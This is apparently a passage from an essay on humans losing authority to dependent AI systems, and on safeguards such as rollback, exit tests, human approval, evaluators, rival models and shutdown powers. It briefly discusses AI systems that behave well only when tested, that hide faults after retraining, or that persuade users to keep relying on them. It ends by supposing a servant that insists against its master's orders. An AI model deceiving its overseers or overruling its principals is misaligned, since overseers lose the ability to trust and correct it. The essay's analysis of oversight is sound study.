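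The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

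When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither the AI nor the humans still had a detectable effect on donations. So a single conversation has little lasting effect. But people who depend on AI may talk to it every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that its influence may depend on how often they do.

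This is only indirect evidence about withdrawal. The participants were paid volunteers, the researchers had told the AI to persuade them, and no conversation was about whether to keep using AI. Still, someone deciding whether to give up an AI system may well ask it for advice. If it gives her a long and well-informed case for keeping it, her estimate of the chance of disaster may fall from 20% to 5%. This could happen even if the system has no wish to survive, because the company that sells it has an obvious interest in the advice it gives. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models argue for.

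### How an arrangement could become permanent

Dependence that is hard to end can become easier to end, because people can retrain, rivals can appear, and a new generation can want something different. Lock-in, by contrast, means that some feature of the world will very probably last for a very long time. *What is lock in* collects definitions of the term, including one by the physicist Jess Riedel, who says it happens when a single AI-based authority stands above all others and its values never change.

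*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do the mental work people do would probably make it technically possible for an institution to pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Regimes have fallen to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of their leaders, changes in technology or society that favoured new values, and trouble from within. An institution run by AI might avoid all of these. It could store its founding aims in many places and use the other copies to correct an error in one. Because written aims can be reinterpreted, it could also preserve AI systems that understand what the founders meant, and restart them from a saved copy if they drifted from that understanding. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and police, there would be no human soldiers or police to refuse an order to put down a revolt.

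To last, an arrangement would first have to be strong enough that no outsider could overthrow it. So the rivalry that puts anyone who withdraws alone at a disadvantage also makes it harder for any one arrangement to become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues also treat whether lock-in is possible, whether it is likely and whether it would be bad as separate questions. It might not be bad if, for example, people locked in their own right to switch AI off.

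Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he names lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". No one can test a claim about a million years, but a loss of control that lasted only a few centuries would still be longer than anyone's lifetime.

### Why AI may be easier to give up than a human expert

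The saved copies that could keep a regime from changing could also help people reverse a decision. A company that distrusts its new AI model can return to the previous one, which works exactly as it did before, whereas a landowner can't get her steward back as he was before he became dishonest.

A company that can go back to an older model loses only the difference in value between the two. If the new model is worth 100 to the company and the old one 85, going back loses the company 15. Going back doesn't help if the older model has the same fault, and the company loses far more if it has rebuilt everything around what only the new model can do.

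People can also test AI in ways they could never test a steward. They can put copies of a system in the same tempting situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. If the system misbehaves in one trial in 1,000, 3,000 independent trials have a 95% chance of catching it. But such tests reveal little about situations nobody has thought of, and a system that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in tests.

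When developers find a fault in an AI system, they can retrain it, although the training may teach it to hide the fault. They can also examine the system's internal workings, which no king could do with a minister's mind. Researchers have found patterns of activity in AI models that are associated with particular ideas, and can sometimes change a model's behaviour by altering them, but they understand only part of how the models work.

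Separately built systems can check one another, and a person may be able to judge between them without being as capable as either. In a debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured what the models believed and then had them debate subjective questions. The results suggest that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that holds for much more capable systems, which the paper leaves open, a judge could rely on AI auditors without trusting any one of them. The people in Hackenburg's experiments, who could not tell true claims from false ones, had no second AI to point out the errors.

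Unlike an expert who jealously guards his knowledge, AI can also teach people the work it does. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which people became better at board games through exposure to AI that could beat the best human players. They had less success when they gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their past conversations. Those debaters then made 54% more checkable claims, but their gain of 1.0 point in persuasiveness could easily have been chance. However, eight hours is a short time to learn, and part of the AI's advantage was typing speed, which people can't learn to match.

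Finally, an AI system may want nothing for itself. Ministers want money, status and good posts for their relatives, and the capable agent in Aghion and Tirole's model keeps quiet to get his favourite project. A system with no favourite project has no reason to keep its users ignorant, and might help people to replace it as readily as it helps with anything else. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the danger of extinction seriously, say that a capable system need not seek power or resist being stopped, and that switching off a system that runs on known computers is often an effective safeguard.

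People have to prepare to use most of these advantages before they need them. A saved copy of last year's model does little for a hospital if nobody has kept the computers to run it, or if nobody remembers how the wards worked before the new model arrived.

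## Which safeguards slow or reverse the drift

Some safeguards return real authority to the master, some only slow its loss, and some only record where authority lies, which is useful only if somebody acts on the record. A hospital that still runs last year's AI model on two of its wards can switch back to it quickly if the new model goes wrong. But keeping the old model doesn't help doctors judge the new one's advice or show managers who is really making the decisions.

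### How the US Congress rebuilt its expertise

In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that congressional committees took advice on science programmes from the scientists who had conceived them and would spend the money. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, insisted that year that members were "not the rubber stamps" of the executive branch, but admitted that they had to take a great deal on faith. Both remarks appear in the Congressional Research Service's 2020 history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

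Congress responded by hiring more experts of its own. A 1970 law turned its reference service into the Congressional Research Service and gave its committees more staff. Congress added the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 and the Congressional Budget Office in 1974. The budget office helped offset the information advantage President Nixon had through the White House's own budget staff, according to Brookings' *Vital stats Congress has a staffing problem too*. The staff counts below come from Brookings' *Staffs of Congressional Support Agencies, FY1946* (2017).

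| Agency | 1970 | 1980 | 1995 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research service | 332 | 868 | 746 | 609 |
| GAO | 4,704 | 5,196 | 4,572 | 2,989 |
| Budget office | None | 218 | 214 | 235 |
| Technology office | None | 122 | 143 | None |

A master may know only the options the servant has listed, a problem that Aghion and Tirole's equations leave out. The technology office helped with this problem. Its founding law required it to identify other ways of reaching a goal and compare their effects, and its reports set out the choices without recommending one.

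The Congressional Budget Office gave Congress figures to compare with the president's. In February 1994 it estimated that President Clinton's health plan would add about $74 billion to deficits over six years, whereas the White House had claimed the plan would save nearly $60 billion.

*Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (Bolton and Thrower, 2015) provides more systematic evidence from executive orders, which presidents issue without a vote in Congress. Between 1905 and 1944, presidents issued more of them when the other party controlled Congress, apparently to get around it. Congress then had few staff and often borrowed experts from the bureaucracy it was supposed to check. From 1945 to 2013, when Congress had more staff and its own sources of information, presidents issued fewer orders under divided government. Bolton and Thrower also found that the effect of divided government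 varied with committee staffing and spending on Congress.

This is good evidence that a legislature with more resources can constrain a better-informed executive. But the pattern changed in the mid-1940s, long before the reforms of the 1970s, so it doesn't show what those reforms achieved. Many other things changed around the Second World War. And a president who issues fewer orders may still leave his officials free to decide the details.

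### Why Congress closed the technology office

In 1995 Congress stopped funding the technology office to save $22 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The federal budget was then about $1.5 trillion. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) records that the Senate had voted 54–45 to set aside an attempt to save the office.

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment thought its reports took too long and duplicated other agencies' work, and some thought they were biased. Its former director, John Gibbons, blamed hostility to science among some members of Congress, but he also said, in a remark that appears in *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." An office like this is easy to cut because much of its value lies in the bad decisions Congress avoids, which nobody can point to in a budget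 debate.

Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it kept the formal right to have one. GAO later took over some of the work and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. The office had produced about 750 publications in just over two decades, though that count includes background papers and workshop proceedings. Congress began to replace the office on anything like its old scale only in 2019, 24 years after it closed, when GAO set up a new unit and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

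The wider recovery also faded. By 2015 the support agencies in the table had about a quarter fewer staff than in 1970, even though two of them did not yet exist in 1970. House committee staff fell from over 2,000 in 1978 to 1,170 in 2023, according to an article by Saksa in Roll Call. Headcount is a crude measure of expertise, since an agency can replace clerks with analysts, but a master can evidently regain real authority and then stop funding the staff needed to keep it.

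### Knowing enough to judge a contractor

A nuclear power station can't employ an expert in everything, so it hires contractors. In the UK, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects the operator to be an "intelligent customer" for any contracted work that could affect nuclear safety. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) defines this as being able to recognise when work is needed, specify and supervise it, and judge whether to accept it. The operator's staff must understand the limits of a contractor's detailed analysis well enough to challenge it, even if they couldn't carry it out.

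Inspectors can test whether an operator understands its contractors' work by asking it to explain how it chose a contractor, and by having its own staff present the safety case, the argument that the plant is safe. Someone who has only signed a contractor's report will struggle to present that argument.

ONR also requires an operator that relies on a single specialised contractor for essential safety work to justify this and explain what it would do if the contract ended. When a company builds a new power station, the reactor's designer may know far more about it than the company does. ONR expects the company to build up its own capability as the designer's role shrinks, so the company has to plan from the start for real authority to move from the designer to itself.

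ONR supports these rules by citing accidents and near misses in which decisions about contractors played a direct part, including the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion. These examples show that the danger is real, but not how much the rule reduces it. An operator may also meet the rule partly with contractors who work inside its organisation, and their loyalties may be divided. A regulator also needs its own experts to judge whether another organisation is an intelligent customer.

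*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence that a competent buyer gets better results. It covers 96 US federal bureaus' contracts for services and construction work between 2010 and 2015. The researchers measured competence with a survey in which employees rated the quality of their own unit's work.

Simply comparing agencies would have been misleading. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were rated most competent, yet their contracts had more delays and cost overruns than those of the two lowest-rated agencies, probably because NASA and the commission were buying more difficult things. Decarolis and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after relatively young, well-paid employees died, because such deaths lowered a bureau's rated competence for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its contracts.

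They estimated that an increase in competence of one standard deviation, a common measure of how much bureaus differ, cut days of delay by 23% and cost overruns by 29%, and roughly halved the number of contract renegotiations. These estimates were about ten times as large as the simple comparison suggested. They depend on the assumption that a death affects contracts only by making the bureau less competent, but a death could also delay a project because nobody else knew where the files were.

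Cooperation among staff seemed to matter most, although the evidence for this was weaker. If that is right, a firm that wants to be an intelligent customer for AI would need the people who use the system, those who test it and those who negotiate the contract to share what they know. Hiring one expert to approve whatever the supplier delivers would not be enough.

### Keeping skills in use

Since 2019, US airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in flying departures and arrivals by hand and in coping with unreliable airspeed readings. Such rules slow the loss of skill. They also make every airline pay for the training, so none can gain an advantage by skipping it. The practice needs to include unfamiliar problems, since the 747 pilots Casner and colleagues studied had more trouble diagnosing problems than flying by hand.

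Doctors could keep practising by switching AI off on some days. The Japanese doctors who moved between rooms with and without AI showed no decline. But if AI finds growths that doctors miss, patients examined on days without it are more likely to have a growth missed. Doctors can avoid some of this harm by practising on old scans without AI and comparing their answers with what later happened to the patients. This would maintain their skill at judging images, but not at moving a camera through the bowel.

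### Plans for leaving a supplier

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to plan how they would leave technology suppliers that support their critical functions. They must document these exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. Each plan must identify an alternative, which can be another supplier or the firm's own staff. The contract must also require the old supplier to keep providing the service during a transition period.

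An exit plan preserves the master's ability to cope with losing the servant and makes the master's threat to leave more believable. It can fail if the new supplier uses the same AI model as the old one. A plan that works for one bank may also fail if fifty banks have named the same backup supplier and all need it on the same day.

To test whether it could stop using an AI system, an organisation would have to do more than move its data. It could withdraw the system from part of its work for several weeks and measure how much slower the work became and how many more mistakes staff made. It would need to run one test with a different model and another with no AI. A scheduled test shows what staff can do after preparing, so finding out what they can do now requires an unannounced one.

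Suppose an insurer's AI system settles 1,000 claims a day under the supervision of ten clerks. The insurer believes that each clerk could settle 40 a day without it, or 400 in total. If only 300 of each day's claims are urgent, the insurer could manage for a while by letting the rest wait, much as US airports kept operating in 1981 with fewer flights. But a test with the system switched off might show that the clerks are out of practice and can settle only 20 each, which would leave 100 urgent claims unsettled every day. The insurer could then retrain the clerks or hire more, and it would have found the problem while it could still switch the system back on.

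The insurer had underestimated how much it would lose by withdrawing the system, and the test measures that loss. The test doesn't measure whether anyone would notice if the system started rejecting valid claims.

### Human approval

Many laws rely on a person to notice such mistakes. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. People who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's answer even when there is good reason to doubt it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) adds that under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority.

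These duties have not started yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law that took effect that month had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Article 14 is more demanding than a rule that a person must take part in each decision, because it requires oversight to be effective. Someone who can step in when necessary may protect people better than someone who signs every form. But *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that it is hard to specify how effective oversight must be.

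Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of these algorithms and concluded that people often can't do what the policies expect. He also argues that such policies can make matters worse, because having a human overseer makes it easier to justify using a faulty system. He would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before they use an algorithm.

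Several experiments support his doubts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes one in which an algorithm's score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and sometimes widened the racial gap in them. In another, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from AI. In a more recent experiment, cited in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, 40 clinicians checked scans for a torn knee ligament with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI's help.

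That last figure suggests that a clinician's approval is weak protection against the AI's mistakes. It doesn't show that the clinicians would have done better alone. If AI cut their errors from 100 to 50, and 23 of the remaining errors came from following its bad advice, their patients would still be better off.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training overseers with cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it doesn't hurt their careers. Otherwise, an overseer whose manager counts completed cases has a reason to approve everything.

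An organisation can also slip known errors into ordinary work. Airport security does this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. If an overseer catches 6 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 12% and 54%. That range is wide, but even at the top of it she would miss nearly half of such errors. Planted errors also give her something to find, which may help her stay alert. Like simulator training, they can't cover mistakes that nobody has thought of.

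Without such a test, a rule requiring human approval mainly preserves formal authority. The rule guarantees that somebody can give a contrary order but gives her no reason to do so.

### Evaluators, auditors and rival AI systems

Outsiders can look for problems that the people inside an organisation have missed or would rather hide. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company on behalf of an outside organisation. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

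Embedded evaluators could see evidence before the company decides what to publish. But both pledges were voluntary, and an evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason not to offend it. The public may learn little if the company can cut evidence from the published version, as Anthropic did with METR's review. Evaluators who have no power to stop a loss of control can only record it and tell someone who does.

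Audits, which Illinois's SB 315 provides for, have a similar weakness if the company chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work for it, and Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts. An audit also depends on what the auditor measures. To detect drift, the auditor could ask how many planted errors the company's reviewers catch and when its staff last worked without the system.

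A user who can't hire an auditor can ask a rival AI system for a second opinion. Suppose an AI adviser and its rival each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the rival will correctly answer about 90 of the 100 questions the adviser missed, and the disagreement will warn the user. If the rival instead gets 50 of those 100 wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the adviser to 30 of them, the user gets no warning about those 30.

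Different AI models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong on one set of test questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% if they had picked at random among three wrong options. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a second opinion from another model may become less useful as AI improves.

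A disagreement also doesn't show which system is right. In the example with independent errors, the rival is wrong about 90 questions that the adviser got right, so the user faces at least 180 disagreements and has to settle each one. Rival systems help most when the user can check a disputed point. They also make it easier to leave a supplier, which Emerson thought was one way a weaker party could restore the balance.

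### Powers to stop and powers that expire

The right to switch off an AI system is a reserve power. It can return authority to people at once, as the pauses of 2026 did, but only if they use it in time. Such a power can also fail when somebody finally uses it, as it did when Baudouin and Henri refused to sign laws.

A stop is more likely to work if people practise it and decide beforehand what will trigger it. A company might commit to suspending any system that acts outside its authorisation. Managers then don't have to make the case for stopping while they are under pressure and perhaps being advised by the system itself. But they may abandon the commitment when it becomes expensive. In November 2003 EU finance ministers put the penalty procedure against France and Germany on hold, although both countries had broken the EU's limit on budget deficits.

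If the servant's authority has an expiry date, he loses it unless the master renews it, rather than keeping it until the master takes it away. Parliament set such a limit when it granted William III the customs duties for only four years. In the United States, Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers, renewed them repeatedly, and let three lapse in March 2020.

Renewal can become a formality if withdrawing from the system has become too hard by the renewal date. One remedy is to allow renewal only after the organisation has passed an exit test. The organisation would then have to keep withdrawal manageable to go on using the system. This condition should be negotiated before anyone depends on the system.

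### Systems that teach, and systems that share people's aims

An AI system could slow the loss of skill by teaching its users. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. One group used an ordinary chat version, and another used a version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers.

The ordinary version improved students' marks during practice by 48%, and the tutoring version improved them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely prevented this harm, but its users didn't do clearly better than the group that had practised without AI. A tutor based on a newer model might teach more. The experiment suggests that a system's design can determine whether it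 weakens its users' skills, and that high marks during practice don't show whether students have learned.

Users may not choose a tutoring version. Someone with a report due in an hour may leave a supplier that offers only hints for one that will write the report. Schools and employers can require a tutoring version more easily than a supplier can sell one to people in a hurry.

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the aims people want them to have, protects a master in a different way. In Aghion and Tirole's model, it makes drift less harmful but also speeds it up. It raises the congruence α, so the master loses less when the servant decides, but she also has less reason to study the options. In the worked example with a capable agent and a principal who has kept her skill, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 nearly doubles her payoff, from 0.44 to 0.83. The chance that she is informed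 falls from 33% to 9%, and the agent's share of the projects carried out rises from 57% to 90%.

A well-aligned servant might resist this drift if one of his aims were to keep his master able to direct him. A steward could insist that the landowner do the accounts herself every December, even though on any given evening she would rather leave them to him. She might resent it, and if he insisted against her orders, he would be overruling her for her own good. She could avoid being overruled by telling him in advance to insist, while she can still read the ledger.
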